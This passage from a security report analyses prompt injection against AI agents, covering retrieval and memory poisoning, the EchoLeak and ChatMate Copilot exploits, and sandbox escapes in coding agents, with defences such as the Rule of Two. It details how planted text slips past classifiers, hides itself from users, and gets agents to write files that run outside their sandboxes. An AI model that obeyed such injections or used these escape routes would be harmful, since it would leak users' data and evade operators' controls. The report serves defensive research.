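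Collection size had no visible effect on these results, but the scores of competing clean passages did. In MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, the fifth-best clean passage scored 0.75 on average when the attack worked and as much as 0.82 when it failed. An attacker therefore does best with questions that the collection answers poorly.

The attacker must also guess the question and, in many cases, the embedding model. Prefixes that Chang and colleagues tuned on a small Qwen embedding model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's. The researchers didn't test systems that also use keyword search or reorder results with a second model, and either might stop some attacks.

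To measure both factors together, the team gave an agent a real employee's mailbox from the Enron corpus, a public archive of company email. The team asked ten ordinary questions about the mailbox and planted one malicious email for each. The strongest version of the attack put the email in the top five results in 98% to 100% of runs. How often the agent then obeyed the email varied widely. An agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 98% of runs, but ran a script that stole login keys in only 2%.

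In a system where one agent read the email and another executed the code, the script ran 80% of the time. Chang and colleagues suspect that the second agent, which never saw the email, trusted the request because it came from another agent in the system.

### Planted instructions and planted falsehoods

The emails in that test contained instructions, but an attacker can also plant a falsehood, which only has to be believable. It leads a question-answering system to give a wrong answer and may lead an agent to take a wrong action, such as paying the account listed in a forged supplier notice. A filter that looks for commands will find none in such a notice. Training a model to treat retrieved text purely as information doesn't help either, because the model is already treating the notice that way.

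The best-known attack of this kind is PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues released in 2024. Each planted passage combines text that resembles the question, so that the pipeline retrieves it, with a false claim written by a language model to induce the attacker's chosen answer. Xu and colleagues cite a 97% success rate on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, with five planted passages per question. If the pipeline retrieves five passages, all of them can be the attacker's.

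Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted PoisonedRAG passages and counted the answers that contained the attacker's false claim. With one planted passage per question, 64 of 100 answers to Natural Questions contained it, and with five, 92 did. In 91 of those 92 cases, at least one planted passage could produce the false answer with the other planted passages removed, so the attack rarely depended on combining passages.

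#### Chunking and rephrased questions

Benchmark passages are often too short to need splitting into chunks. In a longer document, splitting can separate the part of the planted text that resembles the question from the false claim. Hu and colleagues found that splitting severely weakened existing attacks, and that even slight rephrasing of the question could halve their effectiveness. Someone who tests a company's pipeline with those attacks could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

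Hu and colleagues therefore trained a language model to write planted text that survives both problems. They rewarded it for text that was similar to the question and produced the desired answer from a stand-in model, and rewarded it more if the text still worked after rewording and splitting and if it read naturally. Under realistic conditions, the resulting attack, Confundo, was up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier ones at producing a chosen wrong answer and up to six times as effective at biasing an opinion. The attacker doesn't need to query the target system. Hu and colleagues suggest that website owners could use the same method to deter unauthorised scraping.

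Other recent attacks also work well when users rephrase their questions. Chang and colleagues found that rephrasing reduced retrieval by less than ten points on most collections, and that tuning the prefix on several wordings eliminated the loss.

#### One document or two

Two attacks from September 2026 use very few planted documents. One of them, *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), plants a single document that presents the false answer as an update. The document first states the accepted answer, then describes invented events that overturned it, and finally names several institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. If a reader or model notices that the document contradicts other passages, the supposed update explains why.

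*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the falsehood between two documents, neither of which contains the false answer to the question. In its example, the attacker wants a system to answer that Argentina won the 2018 World Cup. One document says that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic tournament, and the other says that the same team won both competitions, so the model draws the false conclusion itself.

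| | ToxicRAG | InceptionRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Planted documents per question | 1 | 2 |
| Passages the model reads | 5 | 10 |
| Clean passages in the Natural Questions store | 115–127 | 2,681,468 |
| Models | Four small open models | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Success on Natural Questions | 86–91% | 88.0% |
| Success on HotpotQA | 74–80% | 90.3% |
| Success on MS MARCO | 61–63% | 83.3% |

The Natural Questions rates are similar but come from very different tests. Lu and colleagues put the planted documents for 100 questions into a store with just over 100 clean passages, so nearly half of the store was false and the search was almost certain to retrieve planted documents. In their MS MARCO store, which had 9,139 clean passages, a planted document reached the top five results for only 66% of questions, and the attack's success rate fell to just over 60%. The attack apparently succeeded in most cases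 where a planted document was retrieved, so retrieval was the main obstacle.

The ToxicRAG figures also vary between tests. In another test with the same stated settings, Lu and colleagues got 71% instead of 88% for one model on Natural Questions. The attack beat the best earlier method on that dataset by only five to nine points, so its ranking is uncertain.

InceptionRAG passed a harder retrieval test, in which Zhang and colleagues searched the complete collections and both documents still reached the top ten for at least 95% of questions. But splitting the falsehood across two documents succeeded on its own for only 42% of Natural Questions. Short additions that present the text as authoritative or tell the model to connect the two documents raised this to 88%, so the attack is partly a planted instruction. To refine these additions, the attacker may need to query the target system up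 to 25 times per question, which Confundo doesn't require.

Larger models were generally more vulnerable to InceptionRAG. It succeeded in 46% of Natural Questions cases on the small Llama 2 7B and 88% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to reasoning ability, because a model that can't connect the two documents won't reach the false conclusion.

### EchoLeak: from an email to leaked company data

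Researchers at the security company Aim Labs showed in January 2025 that a planted email could steal data from a widely used product. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. The attack, EchoLeak, needed no click from the victim and no access to the company's systems. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace it through five steps:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like an ordinary business request. Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections lets it through, because the text seems to address the employee instead of an AI.
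2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. The retriever selects the email along with internal material, and the model reads them together.
3. The model follows the email. It picks out sensitive information from its context and puts it into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's output filter removes external links in one format but misses an equivalent format.
4. The address is that of an image, so the employee's Copilot window tries to load it as soon as the answer appears.
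5. A browser rule blocks images from unapproved sites, but it allows a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses on request. That service contacts the attacker's server, and the address it requests contains the stolen data.

The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer did not show the employee that the email was a source. At most, the employee would have seen a broken image.

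Copilot could not send email in this setting. The attack instead sent data out through the display of the answer, one of several routes by which data can leave an agent. If the window showing the answer loads outside content, the document search in the office assistant described earlier can also send data outside, although it seemed unable to.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of leaks already found in a dozen other products. EchoLeak went further by bypassing every defence it encountered. Each defence checked for one thing, such as the email's wording or the format of a link, and none tracked private data from a file to an outside server.

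Aim Labs reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May 2025. It became public on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). In GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a copy of the public record, Microsoft classes the flaw as an injection and marks the product as running only on a provider's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said it had found no evidence of real attacks, according to Reddy and Gujral.

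### Memory: a store that the agent writes itself

Many agents keep notes for later sessions, such as a user's preferences or how the agent completed an earlier task. This memory is also a retrieval store, but the agent writes its contents. If the agent reads a malicious page and saves the injected text in a note, the injection outlasts the session. When the user asks about something similar weeks later, the retriever selects the note and the model reads the attacker's text again.

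The note now looks like the agent's own work. In Zhao and colleagues' notation, the text has moved from $C_{\text{env}}$, the part of the context that outsiders can write, to $C_{\text{agent}}$, the part that holds the agent's own output. Unless the harness recorded the note's source, no later check can detect the difference. Deleting the malicious page doesn't help, because the agent has its own copy.

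Xu and colleagues describe three attacks that plant such records: AgentPoison, MINJA and the newer MemoryGraft. All three can affect what an agent later retrieves, plans or does. MINJA only requires the attacker to send the agent queries, not to have direct access to its memory. Chu (2026) reports in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that MINJA planted records successfully 98.2% of the time, but this figure covers only writing the record. To do harm, the record must still meet both retrieval conditions in a later session.

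Chu also cites a study in which planted memories redirected the steps an agent took in other tasks. But no benchmark in Chu's survey, which covers 116 papers and runs to April 2026, tests attacks that persist from one session to the next. A defence can therefore score well on all of these benchmarks and still allow an injection to enter the agent's memory.

### Controlling sources and access

The earliest place for a trust boundary is ingestion. An operator can admit documents only from approved sources and record the origin of each one. Tools such as RAGForensics can later trace a wrong answer to the passage that caused it, so that the operator can remove that passage. Most attacks start at ingestion, but only four of the 56 defence papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed focus mainly on this stage.

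Restricting retrieval to approved sources works best for a store with few authors, such as a company's official policies. It is much harder for a mailbox, which exists to receive text from outsiders. Reddy and Gujral write that, after EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. When those messages are excluded, an employee can't ask Copilot about a customer's email. An approved source can also contain an attacker's text, such as when a colleague saves a supplier's file to the shared drive.

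Access rights for each user provide a second boundary. Before adding a passage to the context, the software checks whether the user may read its source document. In stores that link documents in a graph, a defence called Retrieval Pivot repeats this check at every link the search follows. Such checks limit what an injection can steal, because a search for a junior employee can't retrieve the directors' files.

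Read permissions don't stop the injection itself. Copilot could read only what the employee could read, so EchoLeak violated no file permissions. The attack used the employee's rights on behalf of an outsider, as in Hardy's story of the confused deputy. Write permissions matter too. If only the finance department can add documents to the index used for payment questions, someone in finance has to accept a forged notice before it enters the index.

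### Filtering passages and reading them in isolation

Other defences work after the search has selected its candidates. Many filters assume that a planted passage will look unusual. Chang and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Their planted texts scored higher than clean ones, but repeating the text within the document lowered the score below that of ordinary documents. Masking random words also failed, because a few surviving words of the prefix were often enough.

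Zhang and colleagues tried five published filters against InceptionRAG. On Natural Questions, the attack's success rate fell from 88% to between 29% and 72%, depending on the filter. One filter cut it to 15% on HotpotQA, where the two planted documents seem to have stood out more. The filters helped, but none stopped the attack reliably.

Isolation limits the effect of a bad passage without having to recognise it. The model answers the question separately from each passage, and software combines the answers, for example by majority vote, so one false passage affects only one vote. A related design for agents gives untrusted text to a quarantined model that has no tools.

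RobustRAG can guarantee correct answers to some questions as long as the attacker controls only a limited number of passages. Xu and colleagues report that the guarantee covers 69% to 71% of questions in a multiple-choice test, but only 31% to 38% in another version of the test. This percentage, called certified accuracy, is more informative than an attack success rate in one respect, because it holds for any text the attacker might plant within the limit.

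Isolation is particularly well suited to countering the two-document attack, since the model never reads both halves of the falsehood together. Zhang and colleagues built such a defence, which reduced InceptionRAG's success on every dataset. It also made the system markedly worse at answering ordinary HotpotQA questions, many of which require facts from two documents that the defence keeps apart. Majority voting also fails if the attacker supplies most of the passages.

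### Errors that success rates hide

Most studies judge these defences by how far they lower the attack success rate. In October 2026, Dahal and Xiong argued that this number can hide new errors. For each question, they compared four answers, with and without planted passages and with and without the defence. Let *P* be the share of questions for which the defence removes the attacker's answer, and *J* the share for which that answer appears only when the defence is on. The real improvement is

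$$N = P - J$$

TrustRAG filters out suspicious passages and then settles conflicts between the remaining ones and the model's own knowledge. In a test of one version on 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each, it removed the false claim from 20 answers and introduced it into 20 others, so the number of answers containing the claim stayed at 60. Counting only the prevented attacks would have shown 20 successes and missed the 20 new failures.

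Dahal and Xiong then read those 40 cases and confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only six of the 20 new errors. In the other 14, the defended system mentioned the false answer to question or reject it, and a text search had counted the mention as a successful attack. The researchers therefore had a language model judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim. The table gives the results for 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with one planted passage each. KeywordAgg is an isolation method adapted from RobustRAG, and the warning is an instruction in the prompt to be careful with unreliable evidence.

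| Defence | Answers that contain the false claim | Answers that endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| KeywordAgg | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 70 | 55 |

The ranking of the defences depends on the scoring method. KeywordAgg looks slightly better than TrustRAG when scored by searching for the false claim, but clearly worse when scored by whether the system endorsed it. The warning made the system less safe by both measures, and on HotpotQA it raised endorsements from 35 to 61.

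Isolation is a weak defence when the attacker plants five passages per question. On Natural Questions, among the cases where the judge gave a clear verdict for both defences, KeywordAgg's answers supported the false claim 57% of the time, compared with 3% for TrustRAG. Five false passages can fill all five places in the context, so nearly every answer that KeywordAgg combines may be based on a planted passage.

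Detectors failed more abruptly. Dahal and Xiong tested two that look for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores and withhold the answer if they find any. With one planted passage, each detector caught 59 of the 60 HotpotQA answers that contained the false claim, but with five, each caught none of the 96. This is likely because one planted passage stands out from its neighbours, whereas five similar ones look normal together.

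These tests used adapted versions of the defences, mainly with the small Llama 3 8B, and covered planted falsehoods rather than planted instructions. The judge's verdicts on whether an answer endorsed the falsehood matched those of human reviewers in 64 of the 69 cases where it gave a clear verdict, but it gave no clear verdict on many other answers.

TrustRAG's low rate of endorsing falsehoods may come from vague answers, which would also make it less useful to ordinary users. When Dahal and Xiong gave it 200 HotpotQA questions with no planted passages, the judge couldn't tell whether 147 of its answers were correct, compared with 80 when no defence was used.

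## Code execution: how injected text becomes running commands

An agent that runs code can turn a line of injected text into a running program. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a coding assistant with web access and a shell (a program that runs typed commands). A user asks it to find popular Python projects and set one up. The assistant picks a project, downloads it and reads the README, where an attacker has added a line telling AI systems to fetch and run a program. The model adds that step to its plan, and the shell runs the command, which by then looks the same as one that came from the user.

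Security researchers call this a taint-style vulnerability. Untrusted input enters a program at a source and flows to a sink, an operation that can do damage, such as executing code. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) notes that researchers have long looked for such flows in operating systems, web applications and device firmware. Agents have the same sinks as these older systems, but the model is a new source of untrusted input.

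The model also makes the flow harder to trace. In ordinary software, an analyst can follow a value from one variable to the next, but any word in a model's input might or might not affect the code it writes. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) tests whether software can predict when attacker-controlled text will pass through a model call and reach a dangerous sink. GPT-5.5 scored 50% on a measure that penalizes both missed flows and false alarms, even though it received the source code, the prompt, the model's output and the location of the sink.

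The damage depends on where the code runs. Code running inside a web application can reach the application's secrets and its other users. A hosted interpreter runs code on a disposable machine in a provider's data centre. A coding agent often runs it on a developer's computer, which also holds source code, login keys and browser sessions.

### Frameworks that run model output inside the application

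Frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex give developers ready-made functions for building on language models. One typical function answers questions about a spreadsheet. The framework puts the question into a prompt, the model writes a short Python program, and the framework runs the program and returns the result.

In 2023, many frameworks ran that program directly on the application's server, with few or no checks. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, studied the risk of remote code execution (RCE), which lets an outsider run programs on someone else's machine. They defined a framework function as vulnerable if it accepts a user's text *I*, involves a model *M*, and executes some code *C* that comes from the model's response or from the user directly:

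$$\text{execute}(C), \quad \text{where } C \in M(I) \ \text{ or } \ C = I$$

The tool LLMSmith searched the source code of 11 frameworks for paths from the functions that developers call to the functions that execute code. It found 51 paths, and researchers identified 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and the other let an attacker read and write files. An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 with a prompt alone.

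The team then attacked 51 public applications and succeeded against 17, running code on 16 and manipulating the database of another. That is a high rate, since only 20 of the 51 had shown signs of being able to run code. In 14 cases the attack could give lasting remote control of the server. The attacks worked on 58% of the applications whose source code was public and 11% of the others, but the comparison is uneven because the team had chosen the applications with public code for their use of vulnerable functions.

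The attacker in this study was the application's own user, so these were direct injections. The victims were the company and its other customers, because someone who controls the server can change the application to collect their files and keys. An indirect injection could run code the same way, since nothing between the model and the interpreter checked who had written the text.

A few frameworks had defences. PandasAI restricted the functions that generated code could use, but Liu and colleagues got around the restrictions with built-in features of Python. The early agent Auto-GPT ran code in a container, a separate environment with its own files. Other researchers had already escaped from it by overwriting the file that defined the container.

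#### What has changed since LLMSmith

Liu and colleagues thought that conventional sandboxes might be too large for lightweight applications and could break some features. Cloud providers now rent out disposable sandboxes for this purpose. LangChain and LlamaIndex responded to Liu and colleagues' findings by warning developers about the code-execution functions in their frameworks.

Such flaws have continued to appear. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components and found 41 that an attacker can exploit only through a model's behaviour. In 20 of these, the software ran code or expressions that the model had written. Seven involved database queries, seven involved tool calls, and the rest arose when software displayed or interpreted the model's output. One of the 41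 was in Langroid, a framework that LLMSmith had also examined, but in a different component. That component evaluated an expression from the model, which could give an attacker control of the host.

These flaws are rare among vulnerabilities in AI software, but they tend to be serious. Ma and colleagues found that 51.2% of the 41 were rated critical. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) found mostly familiar weaknesses in GitHub's security advisories for such software, including code injection and command injection.

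AI agents are also worse at repairing these flaws. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of repair agent and model, and the average first-attempt success rate was 10.8% lower than for conventional vulnerabilities. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed only the security tests or only the tests of normal function. The two goals conflict when a patch stops the framework from running model-written code, which blocks the attack but also removes the feature that users wanted.

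### ChatMate: from a document to the host machine

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that EchoLeak attacked, writes and runs Python when a user asks it to draw a chart or process a document. The code runs in a hosted sandbox with no internet access. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) describes how the security researcher Ori Lahav escaped the sandbox.

The attack starts when a user uploads a Word document containing hidden instructions and asks Copilot to fill it in. Copilot then writes and runs the attacker's code. A safety layer normally blocks code that inspects the sandbox, but its decision is based on the code's apparent purpose, so Lahav got past it by disguising the code as a routine task.

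The sandbox blocked access to the internet and to other users' sessions. However, code inside it could contact a management service on the host, the machine that runs the sandbox. That service had full administrative rights and didn't authenticate callers. Flaws in how it handled its configuration files let the sandboxed code write to the host and take control of it. The network block didn't apply to the host, so the attacker could then connect to the internet.

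This gave an attacker the files that users sent to the sandbox. It also let the attacker send instructions to Copilot, because a program's output returns to the model's context and the hidden instructions told Copilot to treat that output as further instructions. The attacker could type a request, have Copilot carry it out with the victim's access to mail, files, calendar and chats, read the answer and send another.

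Rubrik calls this remote prompt execution and presents ChatMate as the first documented case, though it acknowledges a closely related earlier attack, Reprompt. The sandbox held little of value, but escaping it mattered because the attacker gained a way to keep talking to an assistant that could read the victim's data.

Lahav reported the flaws to Microsoft on February 10, 2026. Microsoft fixed the flaw inside the sandbox on March 19 and the escape to the host in mid-April, and paid a $48,000 reward. It registered the escape as CVE-2026-32193, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Rubrik published the details on July 30 and presented them at the Black Hat security conference, where SiliconANGLE's *AI sandbox escape exposes gaps in enterprise assistant security* (2026) covered them in August. Lahav recorded the demonstration after the fixes, so its internet connection to the attacker is simulated.

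The vulnerable service also ran in Azure Container Apps and Azure Kubernetes Service, which companies use to host their own software. An attacker might therefore have reached it through a flaw in an ordinary web application, with no AI involved. Lahav could not reach other customers' workloads from the host because Azure kept them on separate machines.

### Coding agents on a developer's machine

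In July 2026, the security company Pillar Security reported seven boundary failures in coding agents. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) tested two code editors, Cursor (which has a built-in agent) and Google's Antigravity, along with OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*.

The sandboxes in these products generally let the agent change files inside the project folder, or workspace, but protect the rest of the computer. In almost every case, the hijacked agent stayed within those limits and wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, loaded or treated as safe.

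| Product | What the agent used | What acted on it outside the sandbox | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | Operating-system features that the sandbox's rules didn't block | macOS | Google called the report valid but the flaw hard to exploit |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | A connection to Docker, which runs containers | Docker's background service | Cursor fixed it; the others did not treat it as a vulnerability |
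| Cursor | The project's copy of the Python interpreter | The editor's Python extension | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git settings in a folder with an unusual name | The editor's Git extension | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Codex | A Git command that Codex considered safe | Git, when someone next reviewed changes | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Cursor | Automation settings | Cursor's automation engine | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
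| Antigravity | Task settings | The editor's task runner | Google called the report valid but the flaw hard to exploit |

Cohen and colleagues sort the findings into four types of failure, each of which rests on a different mistaken assumption.

#### Assuming that designers can list every danger

Antigravity's macOS sandbox allowed every operation except those on a list. This works only if the list covers every operating-system feature that could start a program outside the sandbox, and the list left some out. An agent makes such gaps easier to find because the model can try one combination of features after another.

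The fix is to forbid everything by default and allow only what the agent needs. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI already did this, which blocked the routes that worked on Antigravity, but all three were still vulnerable to the Docker attack.

#### Assuming that project files are passive

Developers use settings files to tell their editors how to build, test and launch a project. Some of these files contain commands that the editor runs automatically. An agent whose sandbox lets it write anywhere in the project can therefore add commands that the editor will run.

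Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, found an example in Cursor's hooks, which are commands that run at set moments, such as when the agent finishes its turn. Cursor accepted hooks in the format of another product, Claude Code, so teams could reuse their existing settings. It let its agent write the file containing these hooks, then ran the commands without asking the user. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 8.5.

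Cohen recommends that editors ask for approval before running a hook from the workspace, and that the request show the command and the file it came from. A stronger fix is to run hooks in the same sandbox as the agent's other commands. Lumia Security found a similar flaw in Cursor's hosted code reviewer, which loaded hooks from code an outsider had submitted for review.

Antigravity's Secure Mode stopped the agent from changing several sensitive settings files, but not the one that defines tasks. Lisichkin (2026), in *A time bomb in .vscode*, used that file to add a task that starts whenever someone opens the project. The task did not run until the user restarted the editor and reopened the project. The editor then ran it with the user's full privileges, outside the agent's sandbox.

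Adding the missing file to the list would stop this attack but not one that uses another file missing from the list. Lisichkin considers a list of permitted files safer, but says it would disrupt ordinary work and still control only what the agent writes. He would rather have the editor stop automatically running settings that an agent wrote.

#### Assuming that a command's name shows what it does

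Codex had a list of commands classed as harmless, which it ran outside the sandbox and without the user's approval, whatever their options. Fogel (2026), in *GitPwned*, found that one of these, a Git command for viewing past changes, could also write to a file. An injection could use it to alter the project's Git settings so that Git ran the attacker's program the next time someone used it to review changes.

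Fogel reported the flaw on January 7, 2026, and OpenAI released a fix on February 4. According to *WS-2026-0013* (2026), Codex now inspects a Git command's options and asks for approval if the command could do more than read.

In MITRE's public record *CVE-2026-19591* (September 2026), OpenAI describes a later, related flaw. Codex interpreted a symbol in PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, differently from PowerShell itself, so it again approved a Git command that could write files. Meged's first bypass of Claude Code had the same cause. Inspecting a command's options works only if the checker interprets the command exactly as the program that runs it will.

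The first reviewers of Fogel's report couldn't reproduce the attack because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel replied that a model may refuse the same text nine times and obey it the tenth. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. An attacker who plants text in a popular project may get thousands of attempts, one for each developer whose agent reads it.

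#### Assuming that a sandbox around the agent limits everything it can cause

Docker Desktop, which many developers have installed, runs a background service with broad access to the user's files. Other programs control it by sending it requests. In *One Docker socket to rule them all* (2026), Lisichkin shows that agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could send such requests from inside their sandboxes. The agents could therefore use Docker to write files outside the workspace, which they could not do directly.

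The risk was already well known. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) points out that Docker's own documentation tells administrators to let only trusted users control the service. AI-Jail, another sandboxing tool, also used to allow Docker access by default but now requires users to turn it on.

The three vendors disagreed about whether this was a vulnerability. Cursor rated it high severity and fixed it. OpenAI paid a reward and agreed that the behaviour was unintended, but classed the report as informational because Codex denies such connections unless the user's settings allow them. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk. Pillar's overview lists the issue as fixed, but Lisichkin's account supports that only for Cursor.

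The attack required network access, which users had to turn on in Cursor and Codex, so OpenAI's classification is reasonable for people who keep the default settings. But a developer who turns on network access to let an agent download a package probably doesn't expect to expose every file in their home folder.

#### Boundaries that the model could move

Another failure, outside Pillar's four types, affected both Cursor and Codex. The agent chooses a working folder for each command, and the sandbox used that choice to decide where the command could write. A hijacked agent could therefore widen its sandbox by choosing a different folder. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-50548* explains that in Cursor, the agent could then overwrite the program that enforced the sandbox, so that later commands ran without one. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0. Fogel describes a similar flaw in an earlier version of Codex.

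### Google's case that the flaws were hard to exploit

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity, reasoning that an attacker would need to deceive the user or get a developer to trust a repository containing an injection. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch either flaw. Pillar responded that opening repositories written by other people is the everyday risk that coding agents introduce.

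Google has a point, because the attack depends on several steps. The developer has to open the poisoned project, the model has to follow the injected instructions and, in the task-settings case, someone has to reopen the project later. But only the model's following the instructions is unusual. Developers routinely open strangers' code and restart their editors, and a planted task can run whenever the project is next reopened.

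Google has treated similar problems more seriously. SecurityWeek reports that in February 2026 Google patched another Antigravity flaw, also reported by Pillar, that let an injection run code through the file-search tool. Google also gave the maximum severity rating to Gemini CLI's automatic trust in project settings, described earlier. In that case Gemini CLI was running unattended, so an attacker didn't need to persuade a developer, which probably explains much of the difference in ratings.

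### Adding the programs that read an agent's output

A threat model for a coding agent usually lists the files, credentials and network addresses the agent can reach. Pillar's findings show that this list is too short. Cohen and colleagues argue that the assets at risk include everything the agent can write that the host later trusts. Techzine concludes that a sandbox protects the computer only if software outside the sandbox treats the agent's files as untrusted.

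An analyst can find the missing assets by starting with the agent and adding every program that acts on its output. Some of those programs produce output that others act on, so the analyst repeats the step until there is nothing left to add:

$$S_0 = \{\text{agent}\} \qquad S_{n+1} = S_n \cup \{c : c \text{ acts on the output of a program in } S_n\}$$

Here *c* is any program on the computer or connected to it, and output includes requests as well as files. An editor that runs a command from a text file counts, but a viewer that only displays the file doesn't. This definition adds the task runner and whatever its commands start to Antigravity's chain, and the management service on the host to ChatMate's. Copilot's chain also returns to Copilot, where it started, because the model acts on the output of the code it has written.

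Including the task runner in the analyst's graph also changes the privilege-escalation distance introduced at the start of this report. A graph that ends at the sandbox has no path from a README to the user's private files. Adding the task runner gives a path of five arrows, from the README to the context, then to a tool call, a settings file, the task runner and finally the private files.

To make these links easier to control, Cohen and colleagues recommend that products record whether each file came from the user, the original repository or the agent. An editor could then apply stricter rules to settings that the agent wrote. Pillar sells a product that monitors these links, so it has a commercial interest in the advice, but its findings show why the record would be useful.

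Special rules for settings files can't cover everything a coding agent writes, because developers use these agents mainly to write programs that they will run. A hijacked agent that can't add a hook could put the same command in a test, and the developer would run it along with the others. So the agent's code also needs to run in a sandbox, at least until someone has reviewed it.

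## What the three threat models share and where they differ

In all three threat models, the attacker can write text that enters an agent's context but can't alter the software that handles it. The text may arrive in a stranger's email, a passage planted in a search index, or a doctored README or skill file. In each case it reaches a model whose harness holds somebody else's permissions. It causes harm only if the model's output takes effect, which happens when the harness sends a message, runs a program or shows someone an answer that they believe. *APEX* (2026), a paper on a defence for agents, calls this point the execution boundary.

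An analyst can therefore learn a lot from a list of what an agent can do, without knowing the wording of any attack. Two rules of thumb turn such a list into a test.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) tells users not to combine three abilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it to the attacker, but removing any one of these abilities prevents that theft.

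The advice is mainly for people who assemble their own agents from MCP tools. A vendor can fix a leak in its own product, but it can't control what happens when a user connects its mail reader to another company's database. A single MCP server can also supply everything an attacker needs. GitHub's server could read public issues, which anyone can write. It could also read private repositories and create pull requests that exposed their contents.

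The office assistant from the start of this report fails the test because its document search returns confidential files, its mailbox accepts messages from strangers, and its mail sender can reach any address. The company could limit the mail sender to staff addresses and cut off the Python sandbox's network access. The employee could still have the assistant send the Project X summary to a manager, but the assistant could no longer write to customers.

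Suppose the company makes both changes and also lets Python save its results in the shared project folder. A stranger's email could get the assistant to overwrite the budget spreadsheet. No data leaves the company, so the agent passes Willison's test, but the company loses the figures. The redirected payout that Mellafe Zuvic describes is the same kind of harm, since the attacker receives money without learning any secret.

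### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers the spreadsheet as well. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent may have at most two of these three properties in a session. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft, whereas property C includes any change the agent can make.

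Meta modelled the rule partly on a 2019 guideline for Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. The guideline tells programmers to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025, *Chromium Docs*). Browser engineers can often comply by using a safer language, which users don't notice. Meta's rule is harder to follow because users want agents with all three of the properties it covers.

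The choices Meta describes for an imaginary email agent also apply to the office assistant. To remove A, the company would admit mail only from trusted senders, so the assistant couldn't summarise a new customer's message. To remove B, it would run the assistant in a test environment without real data, where the assistant couldn't do the task at all. To restrict C, it would let the assistant write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. Restricting C is the most practical choice here because the employee named the recipient.

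It doesn't prevent every harm. A stranger could pose as a supplier and email an invented cost for Project X. The assistant would add it to the total and send the summary to the manager, who is a trusted recipient. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's response, which it classes as a lower-consequence outcome. That classification is fair for a chat about holiday destinations, but not if the manager approves a payment based on the total.

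The rule also depends on what counts as a sensitive system. An agent that reads public comments and posts replies from a company's account may hold no private data. If the company doesn't consider the account sensitive, the agent has only A and C and can run unsupervised, although an injection could make it post anything. If the company treats every system that an attacker could usefully alter as sensitive, any agent that can make a harmful change has B. The rule is then stricter and requires supervision for any agent that reads strangers' text and can change something that matters.

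Meta lets an agent switch configurations during a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The change has to be one-way because an injection from the web stays in the context. A new session starts with a fresh context, but notes the agent wrote after reading untrusted text should still count as untrusted input there.

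### How data can leave an agent

Property C is the hardest to check, because data can leave through features that nobody thinks of as communication:

- The agent sends a message, as in the LivePI attacks that forwarded a summary of the inbox.
- The agent visits a website. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, records a case in which a poisoned online guide made Google's Antigravity collect login details and code, then leak them by opening a malicious site in its browser.
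- The window that displays the answer loads an image from an address containing the data, as in EchoLeak.
- The user clicks a link in the answer, and the link's address contains the data.
- The agent or its workflow publishes something, such as a pull request, a comment or the output of a command.
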